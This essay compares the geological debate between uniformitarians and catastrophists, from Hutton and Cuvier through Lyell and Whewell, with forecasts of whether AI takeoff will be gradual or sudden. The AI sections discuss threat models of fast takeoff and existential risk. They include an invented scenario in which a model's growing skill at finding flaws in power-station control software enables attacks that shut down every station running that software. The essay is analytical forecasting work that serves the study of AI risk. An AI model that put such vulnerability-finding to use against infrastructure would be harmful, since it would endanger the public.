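# Hutton's uniformitarianism, catastrophism, and whether AI risk arrives gradually or suddenly

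## The two disputes and how an analogy can support a forecast

Uniformitarianism and catastrophism are rival views of how the Earth came to look as it does. In 1785 the Scottish geologist James Hutton proposed that land wears away, settles on the sea floor, hardens and rises again, in cycles with no visible beginning or end. Charles Lyell built on Hutton in his *Principles of Geology* (1830–1833). He held that geologists should explain past changes by causes now at work, such as rivers, volcanoes and earthquakes, acting at about their present strength over an immense time. His doctrine conflated four separate claims of uniformity: of law, process, rate and state. Catastrophists, among them the French anatomist Georges Cuvier, thought that rare and violent events had caused much of the change, and they could point to strata where whole groups of animals vanish. The Cambridge scholar William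 Whewell coined the name "Uniformitarians" for Lyell's camp in 1832, according to the essay *Lyell Interrupted*. Lyell's view prevailed for more than a century, but geologists today accept mostly slow change with occasional catastrophes.

The dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the future, specifically how AI will go from human level to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, describes the main positions. On the gradual view, the transition takes years, and each advance has visible effects before the next one arrives. On the rapid view, AI systems that do AI research make years of progress in months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory where outsiders cannot see it. Some forecasters call the two sides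 "gradualists" and "catastrophists", after the geologists. The difference matters in practice because, as the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, a slow transition leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, while a sudden one comes with little warning.

### The vocabulary of AI progress

A *model* is the program at the core of an AI system. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers and hardly at all on rules written by a programmer. *Training* sets those numbers. A computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output (the *loss*), adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Training requires *computing power*, or compute, which is one of the *inputs* to AI progress, along with data and research effort. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training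 compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010, which compounds to a factor of about one million to sixty million over ten years.

Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of its error, falls with compute according to a power law, L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C the compute, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same fraction, which is about 3.4 percent if b = 0.05. People who expect smooth progress rely on this regularity. Because people don't ultimately care about the loss, researchers also use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. On MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, which covers 57 subjects, leading models went from about 44 percent in 2020 to more than 86 percent by 2024. Human experts score around 90, so the test can show little further improvement. A flattening benchmark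 curve may therefore reflect either slower progress or a test with too few hard questions.

*Take-off* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Most arguments about its speed turn on *research feedback*, in which AI does AI research and so progress speeds up further progress. Whether this feedback runs away depends on what slows it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people reason about long-term technological change, describes a race between innovations and bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster than new ideas can clear them, technology stagnates. If ideas clear them as fast as they appear, growth stays steady. If ideas clear them faster, each advance makes the next one easier and growth accelerates. The most extreme view is the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude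 more intelligent than the average human. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind it lack adequate support.

### Three questions inside "gradual" and "sudden"

A forecaster who calls AI progress gradual may mean that capability grows slowly, that it grows without jumps, or that harm builds up over time rather than arriving all at once. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

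Even the speed of an AI take-off has competing measures. Sarma and colleagues report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI and calls a take-off fast only if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. He calls a take-off slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, which would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. The two measures can give different results if AI capability grows quickly in a laboratory before it affects the wider economy.

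Discontinuous progress is different from fast progress, though the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that people often conflate the two. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a definition that distinguishes them. A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a measure that doubles every year rises eightfold overnight, it has doubled three times, so the discontinuity is about three years. A measure that has always doubled every month and continues to do so grows about four-thousandfold in a year with no discontinuity.

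Inferring the pace of effects from the pace of their causes is most damaging when the effect in question is harm. *Self-Organized Criticality and Punctuated Equilibria*, a physics paper on evolution, traces this mistake to Lyell, who assumed that steady causes would produce smooth change. This amounts to assuming that small impacts have small effects. Yet strain in the Earth's crust builds up over decades or centuries, and the earthquake that releases it is over in minutes. In the AI debate, Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, cautions that take-off speed refers to how quickly the systems' intelligence changes, not to the changes people would perceive around them. The phrase "intelligence explosion" encourages the confusion because it suggests a physical blast.

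Arguments that draw conclusions about harm from claims about growth are easy to find. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 lines of argument about existential risk from AI. In one, the premise is that current progress is narrow and gradual, and the conclusion is that an AI catastrophe is neither imminent nor credible. In another, the premise is that development is step-by-step and human-guided, and the conclusion is that a sudden takeover is unlikely. Elsewhere the catalogue includes a claim that would connect growth to harm, which is that without a fast take-off, society has time to observe, debate and respond. That claim is about people, and it could be false even if AI progress is smooth by every measure.

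An invented case shows how. Suppose a model's skill at finding flaws in the control software of power stations is measured by the longest job it can finish, in hours of an expert's work. That length starts at one hour and doubles steadily every five years. Breaking into a station takes a 30-hour job, and a partly completed attack does nothing. After twenty years the model can finish 16-hour jobs, and no station has ever failed. After twenty-five it can finish 32-hour jobs, and within a single week attackers shut down every station that runs the software. The harm was sudden even though capability grew slowly and without a jump. Someone could have foreseen the attacks from the curve, but only if they knew that a break-in took a 30-hour job.

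Capability can also jump while harm builds up gradually. Suppose a new training method gives a hiring model ten years' worth of accuracy gains in one month, and the model then barely improves for a decade. Employers take it up one by one, and its unfair rejections add up over fifteen years. So "AI will be gradual" is not a forecast until the speaker says which quantity they mean.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

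Someone who argues from analogy starts with a case that people understand fairly well, the *source*, and a case they want to know about, the *target*. They list what the two have in common, pick out a further feature of the source, and conclude that the target has that feature or something like it. The lack of resemblance between rock and software does not by itself undermine an analogy between them. The psychologist Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that an analogy carries over a system of relations, and that the things related may bear little or no resemblance to their counterparts.

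The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose account of 1966 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out, wrote such arguments as a table with one column for each case. Likenesses and differences run across the table. Causes run down it, within a column. A crude argument from slow geology to slow AI would look like this:

| | Source: the Earth | Target: AI |
|---|---|---|
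| Known likeness | Small changes, such as a river's yearly wear on its bed, add up to large ones | Small gains in method and computing power add up to large gains in ability |
| Known difference | No river alters its course because of a forecast | Companies and governments do |
| Feature to carry over | Great changes took an immense time | Powerful AI will take a long time (the conclusion in question) |

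Hesse set three conditions for an argument by analogy. First, the two cases must share observable properties. Second, those properties must be causally connected in the source case to the feature being carried over, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. Third, the cases must have no known difference in a property essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. Fluid is conserved, so when they found that heat is not, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard.

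These conditions are a little too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without any observable likeness. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He noted that points attract the fluid and proposed an experiment to see whether they attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points, but a strong correlation was enough to make the test worth running.

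The philosopher Paul Bartha keeps what is sound in Hesse's demands and starts from the connection inside the source. On his 2010 account, an advocate of an analogy must state exactly how the known likenesses in the source bear on the further feature, which is the *prior association*. There must also be *potential for generalisation*, meaning reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. For the analogy in the table above, the prior association is that great geological changes took a long time because the yearly change was tiny and roughly constant. A river that lowers its bed by a tenth of a millimetre a year needs ten million years to cut a gorge one kilometre deep. Training compute has instead multiplied from year to year, and at fivefold annual growth it rises a millionfold in under nine years. Because the connection that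 made geological change slow is missing, the analogy does not support the conclusion about time. It still supports the weaker conclusion that large results can come from many small steps, but that addresses the dispute about jumps, not the one about speed.

Counting likenesses would have missed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, which makes it more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold works against life, so this extra likeness weakens the argument, and the ancient planet was probably more habitable.

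Nobody has managed to turn such judgements into a general rule. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks nobody will, because each analogy rests on some particular fact about the cases being compared, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal logic of analogical reasoning. A good analogy also doesn't always yield a probability, and often shows only that an idea deserves investigation. This limits its use to forecasters. An analogy with geology might justify including a sudden take-off among the scenarios to prepare for without establishing whether its probability is 2 percent or 40 percent.

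### Predictions, methods and warnings

"The Earth's history was mostly slow with rare catastrophes, so AI's will be too" is a prediction. To support it, the same causal connection must hold in the Earth's crust and in computing, and the gorge shows how easily such a connection can fail. Geology can also teach a method, which requires much less similarity between the two. A forecaster can explain the unseen by causes already known to operate, whether or not AI resembles a river. Under this method, anyone who proposes a jump should name its cause, and anyone who denies one should say what keeps the trend going. *Lyell Interrupted* describes a distinction, customary since 1965, between uniformity as a rule of procedure and uniformity as a testable theory that rates or material conditions stay the same, so one can keep the rule even after finding the theory false.

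An analogy used as a warning compares different things. Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), an essay on the history of ideas about human extinction, recounts how scientists from the mid-nineteenth century onward held that natural disasters are always local. The asteroid hypothesis of 1980, and the discovery of the crater about ten years later, overturned this view. If the episode holds a lesson for AI, the source of the analogy is the geologists and the target is the AI forecasters, rather than the rocks and the AI models. The causal connection would be that people who treat a steady rate as part of sound method stop looking for exceptions. This could hold among forecasters, since extrapolating a trend assumes continuity and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The analogy is weakened, though, because AI forecasters openly argue about sudden jumps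 and no orthodoxy forbids the subject.

*Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) gave astrobiologists a warning of this sort. It finds a "hidden uniformitarianism" in the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that life must be extremely rare on Earth-like planets. Carter compared the time that life needs to evolve with the time that astrophysics allows. If the bursts of extinction that interrupt evolution become more or less frequent as a galaxy ages, that comparison changes with time, and his conclusion no longer follows. This objection doesn't require galaxies to behave like sediment, because the paper takes from geology only the suspicion that someone has assumed a constant rate without saying so.

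Nobody appears to have argued the comparison between geology and AI at length in print, though forecasters have borrowed the labels, mostly in online discussion. Fisher and Severini come close by treating disputes about AI's future as disagreements over the history of technological change, but they draw on the history of coal output, microchips and research productivity. Salon traces a line from geologists' change of mind to present fears of extinction but does not discuss what shape AI progress will take. There is existing literature on the geology, on AI forecasts and on the theory of analogy, but mostly not on the links from a particular geological lesson to a particular AI forecast. Unless a named work supplies such a link, it is new reasoning and rests only on the argument given for it.

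## The geological debate from Hutton to Whewell, 1785–1840

AI forecasters have borrowed their labels from a geological dispute that began before the labels existed. Whewell coined "uniformitarianism" in 1832 to name Lyell's camp, but Hutton had died in 1797. Cuvier died in 1832, having done all his geology before there was a catastrophist camp. The men now grouped under the two labels were often answering different questions, so their arguments are best considered one at a time.

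### Hutton's self-repairing Earth

Hutton had trained as a physician and then farmed for years in the Scottish Borders, and his theory starts from a farmer's problem, the loss of soil. Plants need soil, which Hutton explained in *Theory of the Earth* (1788) is nothing but the debris of solid rock, and running water carries it down to the sea. The land must therefore waste away for anything to live on it, and if nothing replaced what was lost, there would eventually be no land left. Hutton compared the globe to a machine built to be habitable, then asked whether it might also resemble a living body, which repairs itself as it wears. Without such repair, he reasoned, the Earth would have to be either intentionally imperfect or not the work of infinite power and wisdom.

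Hutton accepted neither alternative, so he looked for a process that restores the land. An essay in the review Inference traces his method to fieldwork, farming and deism, the belief in a creator who designed the world and then left it to run. The cycle he proposed has four stages. Weather and rivers break down the land. Currents spread the debris over the sea floor, where it settles in layers with the shells of sea creatures. Heat from inside the Earth hardens the layers into stone, then raises the stone above the water, where erosion begins again.

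Hutton had evidence for much of this. He argued that a single cockle shell in marble from the top of the Alps or the Andes proved that the whole bed had formed under the sea. In 1785, at Glen Tilt in the Highlands, he found veins of granite running through older rock, which meant the granite had once been liquid and had forced its way in. The heat was harder to establish. Critics objected that strong heat turns limestone into quicklime by driving off its gas, and Hutton answered that the weight of the sea would hold the gas in. His friend James Hall waited until after Hutton's death, then sealed powdered chalk in gun barrels, heated them, and got something close to marble.

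The most famous evidence for Hutton's theory came after his paper was first read at the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1785. In June 1788, according to the American National Center for Science Education, he went by boat to Siccar Point on the Berwickshire coast with Hall and the mathematician John Playfair. There, nearly vertical layers of grey rock end abruptly at an eroded surface, and gently sloping red sandstone lies across their broken edges. Geologists call such a surface an unconformity. In Hutton's explanation, sediment first settled in flat layers on a sea floor and hardened. Something then tilted the layers on end and raised them, and erosion wore away their tops. The land sank, new sand settled on the eroded edges and hardened, and the whole mass rose again. Playfair recalled that they felt giddy looking into such an "abyss of time".

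The rock at Siccar Point shows the order of events but doesn't by itself show how long they took, since a violent enough flood could plane off a hillside in a week. Hutton inferred the duration from a separate, explicit assumption that the operations of nature are "equable and steady". He also tried to measure the loss of land directly, using Greek and Roman descriptions of coasts, but found no change large enough to use. If two thousand years of erosion had no measurable effect, removing a whole landmass had to take an incalculably long time. Geologists now put the gap between the two sets of rock at roughly 65 million years.

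Hutton assumed that land wears down steadily, but he did not assume the same of its uplift, a distinction that later admirers overlooked. Whewell pointed out in *History of the Inductive Sciences* (1837) that Hutton never claimed that the forces that lift continents were of the same order as present earthquakes and volcanoes. Lyell thought it a great inconsistency that Hutton's followers explained everything else by ordinary causes and then allowed whole continents to rise in a convulsion. Hutton's firmest commitment was to a world that stays fit to live in, which either gentle or violent uplift can maintain if it keeps pace with erosion. His closing line, that he found no vestige of a beginning and no prospect of an end, describes this balance and follows more from his design premise than from anything he had measured.

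Few people read Hutton, and in the preface to his *Illustrations of the Huttonian Theory of the Earth* (1802), Playfair explained that Hutton's obscure writing had kept the theory from getting the attention it deserved. The title page carries a motto from Seneca about seeking a natural and constant cause rather than a rare and accidental one, which is closer to Lyell's programme than to Hutton's theology. Playfair also added his own arguments, observing that tributaries nearly always join a river at the river's own level. This is what one would expect if the streams had cut their valleys, but it would be an astonishing coincidence if some convulsion had opened them. The geologist Andrew Ramsay remarked in 1878 that very few people still read Hutton, and that those who cared about old geology mostly knew him through Playfair. Whewell was less enthusiastic. He thought the critic Jean-André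 Deluc had completely refuted Playfair on the rivers, and he called Hutton's theory premature, though in a later edition of his history he also described its publication as perhaps the greatest event so far in physical geology.

### Cuvier's extinctions and revolutions

Cuvier's main question was which animals had lived when, a subject that had interested Hutton little. He was well placed to answer it because he worked at the natural history museum in Paris, where he could compare bones from several continents side by side. In 1796 he compared the jaws and teeth of Indian and African elephants and showed that they were separate species. He then showed that the fossil mammoth differed from both at least as much as they differed from each other. If the elephant bones found in cold countries belonged to no living species, they could not be the remains of animals that Hannibal had marched north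 or that floods had carried there, as earlier naturalists had thought.

Cuvier's method relied on what he called the correlation of parts. An animal has to work as a whole, so teeth that cut meat go with a jaw hinged for biting, a gut suited to flesh, and feet that can seize prey. An anatomist who knows these connections can identify a species from a few bones and tell when it is new. To show that an unknown species was extinct, Cuvier also had to rule out that it was still alive somewhere. Fossil shells were poor evidence for this because small sea creatures might survive unseen in deep water, but a living mammoth or a ground sloth the size of an elephant could hardly go unnoticed by travellers. Each such animal he described made it less likely that all of them were still alive somewhere.

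Extinction alone doesn't imply catastrophe, since species could dwindle one by one. The case for sudden change came from the rocks around Paris, which Cuvier surveyed with the mineralogist Alexandre Brongniart in the years before 1811. They found beds with oysters and other sea shells, then beds with pond snails and land mammals above them, then sea shells again. The boundaries between the beds were often sharp. Cuvier concluded that the sea had invaded and left the region several times, and that at least some of these "revolutions" were abrupt. He also argued that the mammoths found frozen in Siberia with flesh still on them would have rotted if the cold had come on slowly.

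Cuvier considered ordinary causes before turning to extraordinary ones. In the 1812 introductory essay to his work on fossil bones, he examined the forces now changing the Earth's surface, including rain, rivers, the sea and volcanoes, and judged that none of them could have produced what he saw. In Whewell's words, he thought that "the thread of induction was broken". Lyell would apply the same test twenty years later and reach a different result. Cuvier also didn't need a new creation after each revolution, because animals could migrate from elsewhere. If the sea drowned Australia, he suggested, and animals from Asia later walked in over new land, a future naturalist would find one fauna directly above another, unrelated one.

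Others extended the case to mountains. Whewell wrote that across much of England the coal-bearing strata are steeply tilted and contorted while the beds on top of them lie much flatter, and geologists inferred a violent episode between two quiet ones. The French geologist Léonce Élie de Beaumont turned this into a general theory. He reasoned that a mountain must have risen after the beds tilted on its flank formed and before the beds lying flat against its foot did. He used this rule to date the rise of one chain after another, grouped the chains by the direction in which they ran, and proposed that each group had risen suddenly, sending huge waves across the land. The rule is sound, but it gives only an interval, and Lyell replied that the interval might be immensely long. Cuvier's evidence from sharp contacts has the same weakness, since two beds can meet at a thin line with a million years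 missing between them.

### Whether the catastrophists were defending Genesis

Popular accounts often portray the catastrophists as clergymen trying to defend the biblical flood story, partly because of the long history of geology that opens Lyell's *Principles*. In *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology*, an introduction written for the Darwin Online archive, Chancellor calls this history highly polemical and says it tied Lyell's contemporaries to an outmoded "scriptural" geology that most of them had left behind.

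Cuvier does not fit the story well. He dated the last revolution to some thousands of years ago and cited Genesis in support, but as one ancient record among several, alongside Indian, Chinese and Egyptian ones. He also placed whole ages of vanished animals before that revolution. Much of the association with the Bible came from the Edinburgh professor Robert Jameson, whose 1813 English edition of Cuvier's essay linked the last revolution to Noah's flood. Whewell was a clergyman, but his 1837 chapter describes forces "changing through immeasurable time". That is hard to reconcile with the claim by García Cruz (2024), in *Charles Lyell (1797-1875) y William Whewell*, that Whewell accepted only the six thousand years of biblical chronology.

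William Buckland, who taught Lyell geology at Oxford, is the best example in support of the popular story. In 1821 quarrymen at Kirkdale in Yorkshire broke into a cave full of bones from hyenas, elephants and rhinoceroses. Although Buckland believed in the biblical flood, he concluded that hyenas had lived in the cave for a long time and dragged their food inside, rather than that the flood had swept the bones there from the tropics. He found that the tooth marks on the fossils matched those a living hyena left on ox bones. He attributed only the mud on top of the bones to a flood, and in 1823 he cited that mud, along with sheets of gravel elsewhere in England, as evidence of the one in the Bible.

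By 1830, according to Chancellor, very few geologists accepted this part of Buckland's work. Adam Sedgwick, a clergyman who taught geology at Cambridge, publicly recanted his own belief in it in 1831 because the gravels in different places weren't all the same age. In 1836 Buckland himself withdrew the claim that the gravels came from the biblical flood. By about 1840 he had accepted the Swiss naturalist Louis Agassiz's explanation that glaciers had left much of the material. Neither camp had predicted this. Glaciers are a cause now in operation, as in the Alps, but no one in recorded history had seen them cover northern England.

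### Lyell's case from Etna and Serapis

Lyell described the book he was writing in a January 1829 letter to his friend Roderick Murchison, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Sir Charles Lyell Quotes on Geology*. The book would argue that the only causes that had ever acted were those still acting, and that they had never acted with "different degrees of energy" from today's. The second claim set him apart from nearly every other geologist in Europe. To support it, he had to persuade readers that small changes, given enough time, could have the same effect as large ones.

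Mount Etna was one of Lyell's main examples. The volcano is almost 11,000 feet high and has some eighty conspicuous smaller cones, each formed by a flank eruption. Eruptions within recorded history had added cones and streams of lava without noticeably changing the mountain's bulk. Lyell asked readers to imagine removing all eighty cones and their lavas. Etna would lose a few hundred feet but would still be the tallest mountain in Sicily, and older cones, now buried, would stand out on its surface. If it had grown at anything like the observed pace, the mountain was enormously old by the standard of human history.

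Judged by its fossils, however, Etna was very young. It rose beside and on top of marine beds whose shells nearly all belonged to species still living in the Mediterranean. South of the volcano, in the Val di Noto, Lyell found a thick, regular limestone that looked as ancient as any in England but was also full of fossils of species still living. If all of Etna had formed within the last short period of the fossil record, the earlier periods must have been longer than anyone had imagined. Lyell also used Etna to argue against Buckland. The small cones on its slopes are heaps of loose ash that a great flood would have washed away, so no such flood had crossed the slopes since the oldest of them formed. Lyell first visited Etna in 1828 and re-examined it in 1857 and 1858 for the tenth edition of *Principles of Geology*.

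Lyell's other showpiece was a ruin at Pozzuoli, near Naples, which appeared as the frontispiece to his first volume. Antiquaries called it the Temple of Serapis, but it was a Roman marketplace, as the National Center for Science Education explains. Playfair had discussed it before Lyell. Three marble columns about twelve metres tall still stand there. The lowest four metres or so are smooth, and marine molluscs have riddled the next three metres or so with holes. When Lyell visited, the floor lay about a foot below high water and the highest holes at least 23 feet above it.

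These facts show that the Romans built on dry land and that the ground then sank until the sea stood more than twenty feet up the columns, while debris buried their lower parts and kept the molluscs off. Later the ground rose again. Lyell reported that the columns were still half buried in the new marine strata until 1750. All this happened within about sixteen centuries, and so gently that the columns stayed upright. A simple average of the final rise of seven metres over that period is a little over four millimetres a year. At that rate, a sea floor would rise by a kilometre in about 230,000 years.

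But an average doesn't show how the movement was distributed over time. Lyell himself connected the rise with the eruption of 1538, which formed a new hill, Monte Nuovo, a short distance away in about a week. His favourite example, the Temple of Serapis, is excellent evidence that forces now at work can move land a long way without wrecking everything on it, but rather poor evidence that they work at an even rate.

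### How missing time explained sudden breaks

Lyell still had to deal with Cuvier's strongest evidence, the places where one set of fossils stops and another begins. He imagined diggers near Vesuvius finding two buried cities, one directly on top of the other, with Greek inscriptions in the lower and Italian in the upper. An antiquary who concluded that the inhabitants had switched from Greek to Italian overnight would be mistaken, because a third city, with inscriptions in Latin, might turn up elsewhere. On this view, the rocks record only scattered moments of a continuous history. Whewell gave a real example, in which English coal strata that seem to end in a violent break can be traced into Yorkshire, Durham and Cumberland, where they pass smoothly into the rocks above.

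Lyell went on to use the same idea to measure time. He divided the more recent strata according to the share of their fossil shells that belong to living species. This share was about 3.5 percent in the oldest group, which he named the Eocene, about 17 percent in the Miocene, and from a third to more than nine-tenths in the two parts of the Pliocene. The share rises as old species die out and new ones replace them, but it measures time only if the replacement goes on at a fairly steady pace.

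The bottom of the scale shows the danger in that assumption. Lyell could find no species shared by the Eocene beds and the top of the older chalk at Maastricht, though the Eocene shared a few with the present. He therefore suggested that more time had probably passed between the chalk and the Eocene than between the Eocene and his own day. Geologists now put the first interval at between ten and twenty million years, well short of the second, and most of them think the fossils change so completely because of a sudden mass extinction. Because Lyell assumed that species changed at a steady rate, he took evidence of a catastrophe as evidence of lost time. He had reasons to think so, since missing strata are common and the coal measures do behave as he said. But his reasoning meant that no break in the fossils, however sharp, could count as evidence against him.

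### The four uniformities

The historian Martin Rudwick and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later separated the claims that Lyell had put forward under one name. These claims differ in content and in how many of Lyell's contemporaries accepted them.

| Uniformity of | What it asserts | Who doubted it in the 1830s |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The laws of nature are the same at all times and places | Almost nobody |
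| Process | The same kinds of causes that act today produced past changes | Those who, like Deluc, thought that some causes had ceased to act; most accepted it as a starting point |
| Rate | Those causes acted at about their present strength | Sedgwick, Murchison, Whewell, Élie de Beaumont and many others |
| State | The Earth fluctuates around an average and has no overall direction | Nearly everyone except Lyell |

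One can hold any of the last three without the others. Huge earthquakes obey the same mechanics as small ones, and a planet that cools slowly and evenly changes in one direction without any catastrophes. Lyell's presentation made the three hard to separate. He described the growth of knowledge as a long retreat from superstition, in which people who had once seen eclipses, comets and earthquakes as omens gradually found that they all follow fixed laws. This made a geologist who proposed an unusually violent past sound superstitious.

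Gould said that Lyell had "pulled a fast one". Every working scientist has to accept constant laws, and Gould thought Lyell's readers came away believing that they had to accept constant rates as well. Max Dresow, who quotes Gould in *Lyell Interrupted*, thinks this underrates the readers. Murchison called himself Lyell's follower in reasoning from the present to the past, but maintained in the same sentence that far more intense causes had acted at intervals. Sedgwick objected in 1831 that the laws of matter differ from the combinations into which matter happens to fall. He complained that Lyell's theory limited the "riches of the kingdoms of nature by the poverty of our own knowledge". This evidence suggests that Lyell's argument did conflate constant laws with constant rates, as Gould said, but did not mislead the people it was first aimed at.

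*Charles Lyell, Geologic Change and "Causes Now in Operation"* (2007) gives a more charitable account of how rate became part of the method. It argues that Lyell was following the astronomer John Herschel, who held that a good explanation must rely on a *vera causa*, or true cause. Such a cause must be known from evidence other than the effect it is supposed to explain, and it must be capable of producing that effect. An earthquake that raises a coast by a metre meets the standard because people have seen it happen, but a single earthquake that raises the Alps does not, because the only evidence for it is the Alps. Taken strictly, the standard rules out any intensity that nobody has witnessed, so for Lyell uniformity of rate was a condition of doing science properly rather than a trick. Even so, a rule about which explanations to try cannot establish how violent the past was.

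Lyell's claim about state got him into the most trouble. Most geologists believed that the Earth had cooled, since tropical-looking tree ferns turn up in English coal. Lyell proposed that climate depends on how land and sea are distributed, with more land making the world colder and more sea making it warmer. As the continents rise and sink, the temperature swings around a mean, in a "great year" that might last millions of years. When warmth returned, the forms of life that suit it would return too. Chancellor gives the example of corals growing again inside the Arctic Circle. Lyell wrote that the iguanodon might reappear in the woods, the ichthyosaur in the sea, and the pterodactyl among groves of tree ferns. He meant similar kinds of animal, since he thought that extinct species never returned, but the geologist Henry De la Beche still drew a cartoon of a Professor Ichthyosaurus lecturing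 an audience of reptiles on a fossil human skull.

The fossil evidence was against Lyell on this point. The chemist Humphry Davy had described the sequence in a passage that Lyell quoted fairly: little life in the deepest strata, then shells, then fishes and egg-laying reptiles, then birds, and the remains of quadrupeds only in recent beds. Lyell replied that the sequence came from poor sampling. He argued that most strata formed under the sea, and that if thousands of fragments of coral and shell yield only a few bones of aquatic animals, we can hardly expect to find the skeleton of a land animal such as a lion. He predicted that mammals would turn up in older and older rocks, and he took some encouragement from small mammal jaws found at Stonesfield in strata from the age of reptiles. But the general order that Davy described has held up. Lyell also had to admit that the arrival of human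 beings was something plainly new, which he set apart as a "moral" event.

Drawing on Lyell's notebooks, Chancellor attributes his defense of such a vulnerable position to fear for human dignity. If life had progressed from fish to mammals, the next step was to say that humans had developed from other mammals, and Lyell could block that conclusion by denying the progression. Neither he nor Hutton, then, based the doctrine of a directionless Earth mainly on geological evidence. Hutton's version came from a belief in a well-designed world, and Lyell's came at least partly from a wish to keep humanity out of natural history.

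### Synthesis or advocacy

Lyell had practised as a barrister, and his critics thought he argued like one. The order in which he wrote *Principles of Geology* gives them some support, because he had written much of his case before he saw Etna. In the preface to the fifth edition, Lyell (1837) recalled that he had delivered a manuscript to the publisher in 1827, with the chapters on the history of geology and on the inorganic causes of change nearly ready for the press. The following year he began the tours of France, Italy and Sicily that supplied his best evidence.

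Some of what Lyell found, however, surprised him. By his own account, he set out with enough faith in his "early geological creed" to be surprised at the Val di Noto, where a limestone he expected to be ancient turned out to be recent. As a collection of evidence, the *Principles* had no equal in English. Lyell gathered examples of eruptions, earthquakes, floods, deltas and retreating coastlines from his own travels and other people's reports, relying heavily on a German catalogue by Karl von Hoff. The principle he illustrated with them was already familiar. Alexander von Humboldt had contrasted sudden commotions with small progressive powers in 1818 and declined to choose between them.

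Lyell's account of present causes was a real synthesis, but his claims about rate and state were advocacy, and they sometimes led him to resist good evidence of slow change. Linnaeus and other Swedes had reported that the land around the Baltic was rising. Lyell made fun of this in his first edition, because the region had no known earthquakes and he knew of no other way for land to rise. A few years later he went to Sweden, saw the marks on the shore and withdrew his objection. He also seems to have noticed the general problem. The subtitle of the first edition described the book as an attempt to explain former changes by causes now in operation. By the third edition of *Principles of Geology*, Lyell (1834) had changed it to "an inquiry how far" those changes can be explained that way.

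### Whewell's objection from short observation

Whewell named the two sides in his 1832 review of Lyell's second volume, though the historian Leonard Wilson dates the coinage of "uniformitarianism" to 1831. Whewell asked whether geological change had been uniform in intensity when averaged over long periods, or whether periods of violent change had alternated with periods of calm. He expected the question to divide geologists for some time into two sects, the Uniformitarians and the Catastrophists. The names originally referred to a disagreement about the rate of change, not to the biblical flood, and both sects could believe in constant natural laws.

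Whewell set out his own view five years later, when he was president of the Geological Society of London. He conceded that geologists may not assume catastrophes and must infer the size of past forces from the facts. Lyell had accused his opponents of being "parsimonious of time and prodigal of violence". Whewell answered that the same rule applied to Lyell's side, and that a geologist who looks for slow causes further than the facts lead him makes the same kind of error. Attributing the breakup of a mountain chain to ten thousand small earthquakes, when the rocks indicate one sudden change, would be no more scientific than the reverse.

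Lyell would have replied that we know the small earthquakes but not the large one. Whewell denied this difference, arguing that we learn how strong a force is from its effects. The height of the Alps tells us about the forces that built them just as the height of Etna tells us about the forces that built Etna, so he saw no reason to make Etna the measure for the Alps. His argument bears on Herschel's standard, under which an effect may not be the only evidence for its own cause. That standard severely restricts a science of the past, because effects are often all that is left.

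Whewell's next argument matters most for anyone who extrapolates from a record. Even a uniformitarian allows earthquakes and eruptions, so by "uniform" he must mean uniform on average, over cycles of violence and calm. Whewell asked why all human experience should include more than one such cycle, and why anyone should insist that man has been "long enough an observer to obtain the average" of these forces.

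He put no numbers on this, but doing so is easy. Suppose a certain kind of upheaval strikes at random, once every T years on average, and people have kept records for t years. The chance that the records contain no such upheaval is e^(−t/T). With three thousand years of records and an upheaval every hundred thousand years on average, that chance is about 97 percent, so a blank record is almost no evidence against upheavals this rare. It is strong evidence only against upheavals that happen more often than about once in a thousand years, for which the chance of a blank record is 5 percent or less. The calculation removes one reason for doubting that rare upheavals happen, but it is not evidence that they do.

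Defenders of uniformity liked to cite astronomy, which explains the motions of the heavens by gravity, a force that acts at every moment. Whewell thought the comparison weakened their case. When Newton first tested whether gravity could account for the Moon's motion, his calculation didn't match because he had used a wrong measurement. Whewell argued that Newton would have deserved no credit for ignoring the mismatch out of loyalty to a known cause. And astronomers who studied the past of the heavens had arrived at the nebular hypothesis, in which glowing matter condenses into suns and planets, which gives the system a beginning. Whewell thought human history was no better a model of steady cycles, since nobody now sees a language develop its first inflections or an isolated people invent writing. He suspected that the whole course of the world was a single unfinished cycle.

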